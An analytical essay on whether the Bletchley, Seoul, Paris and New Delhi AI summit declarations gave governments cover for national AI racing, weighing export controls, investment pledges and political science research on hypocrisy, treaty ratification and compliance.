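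Ministers were slow to be more specific. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, spoke of areas the government "didn't quite agree with", according to MLex. In a written answer on 7 March, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said that Britain had worked hard for a text that balanced opportunity with security. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records that on 29 April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove. The minister Lord Vallance replied by offering to write to her with the "precise details".

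Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Times that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. If the official reason is true, the government objected to what the text left out, so one would not expect to find the disagreement in the text itself. The signatories did leave military uses aside, and they gave no task to anyone working on dangerous capabilities.

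Britain's complaint about the declaration may have been accurate without being its reason for refusing to sign. MLex reported speculation that Britain mostly wanted to side with the United States and so encourage further engagement. Matt Warman, a former digital minister who now runs a trade association, thought Britain was right to do all it could to attract American investment. But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that same week that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington and would go ahead with mandatory safety tests that would cover American companies. His statements suggest that the government was not set on appeasing the United States.

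Britain's official reason for refusing the Paris text was that it was too weak on governance and security. That reason looks weaker now that Britain has endorsed the New Delhi text, which never mentions risk. It could still be part of the truth, since Britain may have expected less from a summit about access to AI than from one that was supposed to continue the work of Bletchley. The speculation that Britain was following Washington fits the record better, because the two countries have made the same choice at every summit. But only the last two summits are much evidence for it, since earlier governments in both countries endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

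### If the declaration was cheap cover, why did Washington refuse it?

The Paris refusal is hard to reconcile with the cover account. If signing a declaration lets a racing government look careful without giving anything up, the leading competitor should be the first to sign. But the United States declined to sign a text that required almost nothing of it, and its vice president said at the summit that the country was ahead in AI and planned to stay there.

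One reply is that Washington no longer wanted to look cooperative. Cover is useful only to a government whose audience would otherwise object, and the new administration may have expected its supporters to enjoy a refusal. Vance's conduct fits this explanation. He left after his speech without staying for the leaders' group photograph, and The Times reported that he had walked out of President Macron's gala dinner in protest at comments by China, though he thanked Macron for the "lovely dinner" the next morning. On this view, the cover account still applies to governments with anxious publics, perhaps including the Biden administration, but does not explain American racing in 2025. That concedes a lot, because the United States has more influence over the pace of the race than any other country.

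The claim that the summit declarations normalised national competition can't be tested by who signed if both signing and refusing count as evidence for it. That would happen if a defender argued that the Bletchley and Seoul declarations had already made racing respectable, so no government needed another declaration by 2025. A signature would then be treated as evidence that governments used the declarations as cover for racing, and a refusal as evidence that the earlier cover had worked.

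The other reply is that Washington objected to particular words. Signing a text that imposes no duties can still hurt a government politically if the language offends the voters who elected it, and this text had "Inclusive and Sustainable" in its title. Reports that American officials bargained over phrases, if accurate, support this reply, since a government that only wanted to be seen refusing had no need to bargain. But the officials may never have meant to sign and may have been trying to influence what everyone else would endorse.

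### The New Delhi endorsement

The same administration signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. A change of wording would explain the reversal if the administration had objected to the Paris text, but not if it had refused to avoid looking cooperative. The Week lists seven headings in the New Delhi text, including "access for social empowerment" and "secure and trusted AI". None of them contains "inclusive", "sustainable" or "safe".

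The subject also suited Washington. In Paris, Vance had said he wanted the United States to be the "partner of choice" for countries expanding their use of AI. A declaration about spreading AI to countries that lack it comes close to describing the market he had in mind, so the United States could sign without giving up any part of its aim to lead. A poorer country may gain from a system that an American company profits from selling, so this does not make the endorsement cynical.

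Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that most people expected the declaration on the Friday, but it emerged late on the Saturday, with both the United States and China on the list of endorsing countries. The wording had been all but final since 13 February, about a week earlier, so the extra day more likely went on collecting endorsements than on a last-minute fight over the text. If Washington did obtain changes, it must have done so before 13 February.

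The endorsement only modestly supports the channel account. The United States is still taking part, which matters if a later host proposes something more demanding. But the text it returned to endorse had no thresholds or dates, and its delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. The symptom account offers a simpler explanation, which is that American policy did not change and this time the text did not conflict with it.

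### Why signatures alone cannot show influence

Governments tend to sign texts that require little of them, which social scientists call a selection problem. A difference between signatories and other countries may therefore have existed before anyone signed, in which case the text did not cause it.

A simple inequality makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose that a government signs when

*G* > *W* + *P*,

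where *G* is the goodwill it expects from signing, *W* is the political cost of the wording at home, and *P* is the cost of any policy it would have to change as a result. To ask whether a declaration influenced a government is to ask about *P*, that is, whether the government did something it would not otherwise have done. With a voluntary text *P* is close to zero, so a signature reveals only that *G* was larger than *W*. The American record in Paris and New Delhi can be explained entirely by a fall in *W*, with no change in American policy at all.

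The hosts add a second selection effect. They want many signatories, so they write a text that the governments they expect to attend will accept. Fewer governments would have signed a declaration that forced them to change course, so the declarations with the most signatories tend to be the least likely to show any influence.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories can mislead in either direction. If cautious countries sign a declaration and countries determined to race refuse, the signatories will race less than the others, and the declaration will seem to have restrained them even if it had no effect. If the racing countries sign for the sake of their image while cautious ones hold out for something stronger, a declaration with no effect will seem to have encouraged a race. Paris had both kinds of refusal, if the US and UK governments meant what they said or reportedly said. Washington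 found too much in the text and London too little. Comparing the two as a group with the 61 signatories would therefore show very little about what the declaration did.

Signatures would be better evidence if signing had required governments to give something up. The Seoul ministers' statement came closest to this, with its planned work on thresholds. The United States, Britain and France signed it, but China did not. France then left thresholds out of the text for its own summit.

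## Did national race policies come before or after the declarations?

Most national race policies came before the declarations. The United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit, and several policies that seem to follow from a summit began with orders or budgets older than its declaration. None visibly originated in a declaration's wording. The summits themselves had more effect than the texts, at least on timing. President Macron and the European Commission announced investment plans at the Paris summit, with headline totals of €109 billion and €200 billion respectively.

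| Date | Summit | National policy or related event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | | US restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| 17 October 2023 | | US tightens the chip controls |
| 30 October 2023 | | President Biden signs an order on AI safety, which also commissions a national security memorandum |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | |
| January 2024 | | European Commission presents an AI innovation package |
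| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | Macron reaffirms nearly €2.5 billion for AI on the first day |
| 24 October 2024 | | Biden signs the national security memorandum on AI |
| December 2024 | | US tightens the chip controls again |
| 13 January 2025 | | UK publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 20 January 2025 | | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| 21 January 2025 | | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a $500 billion data centre venture |
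| 23 January 2025 | | President Trump signs an order on American leadership in AI |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France announces €109 billion; the EU launches InvestAI |
| 23 July 2025 | | US publishes "Winning the Race" |
| 26 July 2025 | | China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| August 2025 | | China publishes its "AI Plus" plan |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | Companies pledge more than $250 billion, by the Indian government's count |
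| 16 November 2026 | | US extends the chip controls to remote use |

R1 and Stargate came from companies, so strictly speaking they are not national policy. The table includes them because politicians reacted to both and Trump presented Stargate himself.

### What order in time can prove

A declaration cannot have caused a policy that a government adopted before the drafting began, but the order of events alone settles little else. If the declarations gave governments cover for competing, they could have made an existing race easier to continue without starting it. In that case, a policy that began earlier should have grown faster after the signing than before it, or its defenders should have cited the summit when critics complained.

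Summits can also affect policy before they take place, because governments know about them months ahead. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023. A minister who saves an announcement for a summit, or hurries one to have something to show there, is responding to the summit before any declaration has been drafted.

A policy that follows a declaration may not have been caused by it. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave governments reasons both to worry about AI and to want more of it, so summits and race policies would probably both have become more common even if neither had influenced the other. Publication dates are also an unreliable guide to the order of decisions, since a government may publish a plan many months after deciding to write it.

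A policy would be good evidence of influence if it did not exist before the declaration, if the policy document cited a summit as justification, and if the host government launched it at the summit. No policy in the table clearly meets all three conditions.

### Policies that were older than the text

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first chip controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said they were meant to protect national security by limiting China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military uses. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the bureau held a briefing six days later where it linked the controls to a broader aim, set out in a speech by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, of the need to "maintain as large of a lead as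 possible" in key technologies. Because the policy treats a lead as a goal, it counts as racing, even though it works by slowing a rival.

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security released two more rules, which it later described as reinforcing the controls of 2022. One of them, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), appeared in the official register a week before the Bletchley summit. American officials had thus tightened restrictions on China about two weeks before both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The loudest objections to the controls came from Beijing and from chip companies, and the declaration gave them little reason to think better of the controls because it never mentions chips. This weakens the case that a supporter of the cover account could make, that the endorsement made the controls more acceptable.

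The export controls did not speed up noticeably after Bletchley either. The US issued two large rounds in the 13 months before the summit and two in the 15 months after it. The later two were *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) and the AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025), which sorted countries into tiers for chip sales. Four rounds are enough to show a large change of pace, but not a small one.

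Two American documents were commissioned before a summit but published after it, so their publication dates can mislead about which came first. Biden commissioned the national security memorandum on AI in his executive order of 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley. He signed the memorandum in October 2024, five months after Seoul, and made it a national aim to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and they published "Winning the Race" on 23 July. The Paris summit took place between those two dates.

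The January 2025 announcements came eight months after the Seoul texts and up to four weeks before the Paris statement. Political calendars explain most of this timing. Britain's Labour government had commissioned its action plan in July 2024, soon after winning office. Trump took office on 20 January, appeared with the Stargate investors on 21 January and signed his order on 23 January. DeepSeek's R1, released on inauguration day, made American politicians more anxious about China, but it came too late to have prompted a venture on Stargate's scale.

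In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, and promised to "secure American leadership in AI". At the launch, Trump called China a competitor and said he wanted the infrastructure built in the United States, according to ITPro's *Stargate project*. The money was private, so Stargate is evidence of national policy only because the president adopted it.

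Stargate was announced three weeks before the Paris summit, though some accounts reverse the order. Anda Bologa, for example, wrote in a CEPA article that the American message in Paris was to scale fast and avoid constraints, and that Washington was "later putting a headline number on that approach" through Stargate. That order would suggest that competition at the summit drew the United States into spending, when in fact Macron was responding to Stargate. Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France* reports that, in a television interview on the eve of the summit, he called France's €109 billion "exactly the equivalent for France" of the American plan, at "the same ratio". He was roughly right by population, since Stargate comes to about $1,500 per American and the French plan to about $1,600 per French resident. As a share of the economy, the French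 figure is about twice as large.

China's ambitions are older still. Ritchie and colleagues note that the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the world champion at Go spurred the strategy that China adopted in 2017, with goals for 2030. The phrase "AI Plus", meaning the use of AI throughout industry and public services, entered the premier's annual report in March 2024, after Bletchley but before Seoul. The plan of August 2025 added targets, including a usage rate above 70% for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Much of this concerns adoption, which counts as racing only to the extent that Beijing wants to adopt AI ahead of others. The 2017 strategy fits the definition of racing better because it aimed at world leadership.

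In Europe, the announcements made in Paris also drew on older plans. France has had a national AI strategy since 2018. The French Ministry of Culture's *France 2030 AI as an accelerator and differentiator for innovation* records that Macron gathered researchers and companies at the Élysée on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, and reaffirmed nearly €2.5 billion for AI. Earlier that year, a commission advising the French government had called for €5 billion a year over five years, which it considered necessary for France to become a leading AI country. The same commission proposed a World AI Organization to evaluate and oversee AI systems. It evidently saw no conflict between catching up and global oversight, and it made both proposals before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

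### Do the policy documents mention the summits?

National race policies seldom mention the summits. The Stargate partners justified their venture by citing jobs, re-industrialisation and the security of America and its allies. They did not mention the two summits that had already taken place, and neither does Trump's order of January 2025. In "Winning the Race", his advisers complained that international bodies had proposed burdensome rules for AI. They listed the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, but not the AI summits.

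*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the chip rule of November 2026, cites no summit, although the rule came after all four declarations. It calls the United States the global leader in "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and presents the rule as a way to stop anyone from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries remotely. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's stated aim of making it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips. He attributes the rule partly to growing worry about hacking and the design of biological weapons. Those are close to the two dangers that most concerned the Bletchley signatories, so a shared fear may connect the rule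 to the summits, but the bureau's release mentions only threats to national security in general.

The content of the rule also traces back to 2022. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed adjusted for the precision of the calculations. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.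 Washington had endorsed a declaration about wider access to AI nine months earlier, and the exception allows for such access through American companies, as the administration prefers.

Two European documents do refer to the summits or to the reputation they created. In his foreword to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, wrote that Britain had a particular responsibility to lead in seizing AI's opportunities, "as we have done on AI safety". Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, had been one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit. Kyle used Britain's standing on safety to support a bid for economic leadership, which is close to what the cover account predicts. But he was not responding to accusations that the government was racing, and a minister would praise his country in any foreword.

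*France 2030* (2026), a May press release from France's investment secretariat (Secrétariat général pour l'investissement), opens by noting that three months have passed since the AI summit in India. It then reaffirms the wish to build a "third bloc" for AI amid growing strategic rivalry. This is the most direct case of a national agency mentioning a competitive aim alongside a summit. But the release followed a different meeting, in Nairobi, and mentions the Indian summit mainly to mark the date.

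In one case, a summit declaration referred to a later national event. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the Paris signatories named the 2025 World AI Conference, held annually in Shanghai, among the "next AI milestones" at which they would follow up their commitments. At the conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. China would have held the conference anyway, but 61 endorsers had already acknowledged it as a place for international AI policy. This was useful to Beijing three days after Washington had published a plan for winning the AI race.

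The absence of the summits from a policy document is only moderate evidence against the cover account, because a government that wanted to look cooperative might mention them in interviews and leave them out of a 132-page export rule. But governments usually give their best arguments when they announce a policy, and the Americans did not mention the summits when they announced theirs.

### The Paris statement and the Paris stage

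The Paris statement mentions investment once, in a passage on energy, without giving a sum or favouring any country. EU delegations had approved the wording by 6 February 2025, before Macron revealed the €109 billion. Nothing in the statement indicates that the summit served as an investment fair.

The French organisers intended the AI Action Summit to attract investment. In a background note of 7 February, the Élysée (2025) called for an "assertive European attractiveness strategy" and a coalition of companies to help produce international AI champions. CSIS thought that the long guest list made a consensus harder to reach but suited France's aim of attracting money. *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (Desmarais, 2025) reports new partnerships, foundations and projects as well as investment.

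Macron kept the diplomatic and commercial parts of the summit apart. On the evening of 10 February he told investors and entrepreneurs that he would return to regulation and the public interest with heads of state the next day. That night he urged them to choose Europe and France for AI, and said "this is exactly what this summit is about". His speech, transcribed in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), went far beyond the statement, which contains nothing similar. He wanted France to accelerate and close the gap, and said of its data centres that "we are back in the race now". Saying "Let's rush", he promised to approve projects as quickly as the state had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral, with one person in charge and a fixed timetable.

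Macron described the €109 billion as foreign and French private investment "confirmed" at the summit. "Confirmed" was apt, because Stargardter, who listed the main pledges for Reuters, traced Amazon's share to the Choose France investment conference in May 2024. The three largest items on his list were up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield and a first phase of €10 billion from Fluidstack, a computing company that had signed a memorandum of understanding. Together they make up nearly three quarters of the total, though €50 billion was an amount that the Emirati investment "could hit" in later years.

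Governments compete to host data centres, but investors can back projects in several countries at once, and the same investors also appear in both the American and French plans. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of Stargate's four initial shareholders. The Japanese group SoftBank led Stargate's financing. Euronext reports that at a later Choose France meeting, SoftBank promised an initial €45 billion for French data centres and Brookfield raised its own plan to €30 billion.

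The EU's announcement had a similar structure. Ursula von der Leyen used the summit to launch InvestAI on 11 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative*. According to CSIS, more than 60 companies and investors pledged €150 billion of the €200 billion, and the Commission's initiative added the other €50 billion. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) says that the Commission's initial funding would come from existing EU programmes. The new element was a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 chips. They would be about four times as large as the AI factories that the Commission had proposed in January 2024 and begun to select in December.

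According to DFRLab, von der Leyen said Europe could "truly lead the race" in applying AI to particular industries. Her words, like Macron's, were stronger than the text her institution had just endorsed. The Commission clearly did not build InvestAI in the five days between the statement's approval and the launch. She may have timed the announcement to the summit, which perhaps also encouraged her to combine public and private money into one large number.

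The New Delhi summit repeated the pattern at a larger scale. Its declaration never mentions investment, but Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said that pledges for AI infrastructure had passed $250 billion during the summit, the largest from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani. Bologa expects the countries that can offer computing power, training and finance to shape the agenda of future summits. If she is right, the declarations will matter even less to governments' reasons for attending.

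At Bletchley, Sunak had used the summit to promote a safety institute rather than to announce investment. The French hosts therefore started that practice by choice, not because of the summit format.

### The best case that the summits influenced policy

The evidence for this case comes from the summit events and from Europe. Macron told his audience that the summit was more than a chance to announce French investment, and called it a "wake-up call for our European strategy". Hosting gave France a deadline and an audience of investors, and the comparison with Stargate gave Macron an investment figure to match. The Commission then had a reason to announce a larger investment the next day. Without the summit, Europeans might have spent similar amounts less visibly, through existing programmes and the annual Choose France conference.

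Visibility matters here because normalising something means making it look ordinary. A head of government who said "let's rush" at the November 2023 AI summit would have seemed to have missed the point of the meeting. By February 2025 Macron could say it as host, with investors in the audience. He was using the prestige of a summit series that had begun with warnings of catastrophe to make a national sales pitch. This supports a modified cover account, in which the summit did the normalising and the declaration had little to do with it. That is still an inference from the setting. Nobody has shown that Macron would have faced more criticism for the same speech at a trade fair, and Anthropic's chief executive called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it had taken this turn.

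Influence could also discourage racing. In spring 2023, Sunak's government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce that would secure "sovereign capabilities" and help make Britain a science and technology superpower by 2030. Ritchie and colleagues say Sunak turned the taskforce towards safety around the time he announced the Bletchley summit. He put it under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written that "we are not powerless to slow down" the race to build human-level AI. The taskforce became the world's first AI safety institute around the time of the summit. Biden's order, which required developers of the most powerful systems to report their training runs and safety tests, also coincided with the summit.

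Both examples are better evidence for the channel account than anything in the later declarations, though neither isolates the summit's effect. The heads of three leading AI companies discussed existential risk with Sunak at a meeting in May, which may have prompted both the taskforce's change of direction and the summit. The timing of Biden's order suggests the summit gave American officials a date to aim for. But Trump rescinded the order within 15 months, before the Paris summit, so the influence did not outlast Biden's administration.

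### The best case that they did not

The United States matters most here, and the summits explain very little of its record. It adopted chip controls, its main instrument of competition, before the first summit, and it never cited the summits in support of them or used one to launch them. Its conduct has not followed its signatures either. It tightened the controls shortly before endorsing the Bletchley declaration, and again after endorsing the Seoul one. After refusing to sign in Paris, it loosened them by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It then endorsed the New Delhi declaration and tightened the controls again. If signing had restrained racing or given it cover, one would expect some relation between signatures and controls that lasted longer than a single change of government.

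Domestic quarrels and relations with China explain these changes better than the summit declarations do. The November 2026 rule appeared three days before Trump met Xi Jinping, and the bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which compiles reports from The Straits Times and the broadcaster CNA, cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's frustration with delays at the Commerce Department and analysts who saw an internal power struggle.

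The argument is weaker for France and the EU, because nobody knows how much investors would have pledged without a summit. Even so, much of what Macron and von der Leyen announced came from older strategies, existing budgets and recycled pledges. France could also have announced investments at another event, Choose France. Amazon had made its pledge there before the Paris summit, and SoftBank and Brookfield also made their larger pledges there.

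## How could a declaration work as cover, and does the record fit?

Most race policies were older than the declarations, but the declarations could still have served as cover, because a government can also use a declaration to protect a policy it already has. A non-binding text can do this only if someone who would otherwise object accepts the words instead of a change in policy. Sociologists and political scientists have studied such bargains since the 1970s, first in schools and hospitals and later in human rights treaties. Their theories differ on whether the words merely accompany the conduct or help cause it.

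### Ceremony, hypocrisy and decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations have rules and departments that hardly affect their daily work because society regards these as proper. Adopting them brings an organisation legitimacy and money whether or not they work. For example, a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner may attract grants and brighter students, though it gets less teaching for each dollar it spends.

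Ceremonial requirements often obstruct the real work, so organisations decouple the two. They keep the formal structure, let their staff do what circumstances demand, and discourage anyone from closely comparing the structure with the work. Their goals stay vague and inspection becomes a formality. Outsiders help, since boards and government agencies find it easier to accept credentials than to check them.

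The AI summits have several of these features. Their goals are broad, no secretariat checks what governments do, and the drafters in Paris replaced a promise to monitor progress on earlier voluntary commitments with a sentence that only noted those commitments. On this theory, a signature shows what people expected of a respectable government that year and reveals little about its budget. Meyer and Rowan also warned that organisations that refuse to take part in the ceremony give up a source of support, a risk the United States took when it declined to sign in Paris.

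However, Meyer and Rowan did not regard ceremony as fraud. They thought that people who profess confidence in an organisation also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. For example, an official who attends a safety summit for show may go home and build a team that tests models. Meyer and Rowan also took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well. Their theory therefore supports the channel account about as well as the cover account.

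*Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) examines organisations that face incompatible demands from their surroundings. Such an organisation can win support by reflecting the conflict in rival departments, rival ideologies, and talk, decisions and products that do not match. The subtitle lists hypocrisy among the "substitutes for action". If talk can substitute for action, a group that has received the talk will press less hard for the action, which makes the action less likely. On this reasoning, warning of catastrophe at Bletchley would make a government less likely to restrain its developers. The cover account needs this claim, which is much stronger than decoupling.

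Krasner, in *Sovereignty* (1999), applied the idea to states. He used the term organised hypocrisy for long-standing norms that states frequently violate. Rulers endorse norms that conflict, such as human rights and non-intervention, and no higher authority decides which should prevail. They mainly want to stay in power, so they usually follow their interests when these conflict with a norm. The norm survives because it is useful to them on other occasions.

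Krasner's theory explains how a gap between words and conduct can last for decades. But it doesn't imply that endorsing a norm leads a ruler to violate it. If rulers do whatever keeps them in power, they would have raced without a declaration too, as the symptom account holds. Describing the summits as organised hypocrisy, in Krasner's sense, therefore doesn't by itself give a reason to think they made racing easier.

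### A gap, or words that enable the deeds

When a government warns about AI and then spends heavily to get ahead, the warning and the spending could be related in three ways. The warning might have made no difference to the spending, which leaves only a gap between talk and action. It might have quietened objectors and let the government spend more, which is the cover account. Or it might have alarmed investors, whom the government then had to reassure. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* introduces the term "reverse coupling" for something like the last case, defining it as actions that counteract ambitious talk and so compensate for it. Britain's action plan of January 2025 might be an example, if ministers feared that the country had become known mainly for worrying about AI.

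The spending looks the same in all three cases, so the evidence has to come from how the people the words were meant to satisfy behaved. If a declaration worked as cover, objectors should have eased off after the signing. If the government was reassuring investors, investors should have complained before the new policy. If there was only a gap between words and spending, neither group's behaviour should have mattered much.

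A text could also normalise racing without any government being hypocritical. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that international documents tend to present AI as the start of a new era, as inevitable, and as a mixture of risk and opportunity. A government that believes AI is coming whatever anyone does will think it can shape AI or miss out, but not slow it down, so it has no reason to hide that it is racing.

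Natorski's evidence applies only partly to the summits. He uses the Bletchley text to illustrate the pairing of risk with opportunity, but his examples of inevitability come from the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's text dates from 2019, two years after China adopted its national AI strategy. He also studied what governments wrote, so his evidence cannot show whether the wording changed what they did.

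### What followed when governments signed human rights treaties

The most relevant statistical evidence on empty promises comes from human rights. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied legally binding UN treaties that no UN body can enforce. They expected repressive governments to ratify such treaties as "window dressing". Ratification would improve a government's reputation, which would make it harder for other states to press for more. The government could then use the treaty as a shield while it became more violent. They also expected campaigners to use the same treaties against the governments that had signed them.

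Their data covered 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each government every year on a five-point scale for murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, mainly using US State Department reports and otherwise Amnesty International's. They then estimated how the score varied with the number of international non-governmental organisations that had members in the state and the number of core treaties it had ratified, out of six covering civil and political rights, economic and social rights, torture, racial discrimination, women and children. They used an ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes that can be ranked but have no natural unit, and controlled for the state's past record, income, trade, democracy and population.

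States that had ratified more treaties treated their citizens slightly worse. Each extra treaty lowered the model's underlying measure of respect for rights by 0.069 (standard error 0.02). When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested the six treaties one at a time, all the coefficients were negative, and all but the one for the convention on racial discrimination were statistically significant. Guatemala shows the pattern at its worst. Its government ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982 and all six by 1992, and abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

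Links to civil society had the opposite association. States with more memberships in international organisations had better records. Going by the published coefficients, about 230 extra memberships would offset one extra treaty. The average was about 500, so a difference of that size between countries is large but not extraordinary. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called the combination a "paradox of empty promises", because governments that ratified treaties without meaning to keep them had also given their critics something to use against them.

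The harmful effect of treaties is the less secure of the two findings. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui acknowledged that they could not tell whether ratification encouraged repression or whether governments that were already becoming more violent happened to ratify. When they ran a version of the model that allowed for differences between years, the treaty coefficient shrank by half, to −0.034, and was no longer statistically significant, while the civil society result held. That version also left out the state's past record, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable.

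A later challenge concerned the reports behind the scores. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), Fariss argued that monitors had come to expect more of governments over time, so a state could improve and still get the same criticism. Because more states had also ratified treaties by the later years, the rising standard would make ratification look harmful even if it were not. After he corrected for the changing standard, ratification was associated with more respect for human rights. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked for a similar problem in 15 countries that ratified the torture convention, and found that the State Department's reports on them did not become systematically longer. But a report can become stricter without becoming longer. Fariss's explanation would also account for why Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's result weakened when they allowed for differences between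 years.

Neither result settles what effect a treaty has, since governments choose whether to ratify. The research makes it plausible that a commitment could serve as cover, but does not show that one has. It also concerns promises with much more content than the summit declarations. Campaigners can quote the article of the torture convention that a government breaks by torturing prisoners, but a government that races to develop AI breaks nothing in the Bletchley text.

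The stronger finding, about civil society, supports the channel account if campaigners can use the summits. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, complain that the New Delhi summit admitted the public for the first time but kept civil society organisations out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. Campaigners can quote a summit's declaration without attending, just as Soviet dissidents could quote the Helsinki accords without having negotiated them. But the declaration has to contain sentences worth quoting, and Bletchley's has more of them than New Delhi's.

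### Why keeping a promise may show little

Even if every government could show that it had done everything it promised in the summit declarations, that would be weak evidence of success. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were replying to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with little threat of punishment and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

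They compared this to a member of a school board who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has harmed the local orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have made few mistakes because they switched to easier music. States similarly choose which agreements to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

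Downs and colleagues therefore looked at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

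Downs and colleagues' review of arms control mostly fits this argument. The SALT II agreement of 1979 would have let the two superpowers' nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both were planning anyway. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious and was violated far more often. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, for example, were nearly 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000. The treaty that removed intermediate-range missiles and the later one that cut strategic arsenals fit the argument less well, because they were deep and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues accepted them as possible exceptions but doubted that they were as deep as they appeared, because the Soviet system whose behaviour they would have changed had since disappeared.

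The AI declarations have almost no depth. No government had to cancel a subsidy, delay a data centre or restrain a developer to comply with one. The Seoul ministers' plan to propose thresholds for severe risk would have required some work, but the next summit's text omitted it. Perfect compliance would mostly show that the governments had chosen commitments that were easy to keep.

The declarations' shallowness also weakens the charge of hypocrisy, because a government can hardly break a promise that required nothing of it. A shallow agreement may do no harm, but it becomes harmful if people mistake it for a deep one and stop asking for more. The argument therefore depends again on how the audience understands the agreement.

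### A threshold for racing

A small model shows when cover would make a difference. Let *g* be what a government expects to gain from racing, and *c* the cost to its reputation. The government races if *g* > *c*. Now suppose that signing a declaration lowers the cost by *d*, because some critics accept the signature as a sign of care. The signature turns restraint into racing only if

*g* < *c* < *g* + *d*.

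The government must have been holding back, and the declaration must have given it more help than it needed to act. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Government | Gain | Cost before signing | Cost after signing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 10 | 12 | 8 | Holds back | Races |
| Already racing | 10 | 3 | 2 | Races | Races |
| Strongly opposed | 10 | 20 | 16 | Holds back | Holds back |
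| Held to its own words | 10 | 8 | 12 | Races | Holds back |

The declaration cuts the cost of racing by a third for both the hesitant government and the one already racing, but it changes only the hesitant government's decision. In the last row, critics quote the declaration against a government that signed it, which raises the cost of racing from 8 to 12, and the government stops racing. This is the rhetorical entrapment that the channel account relies on. Nothing in the model implies that a declaration would lower the cost rather than raise it.

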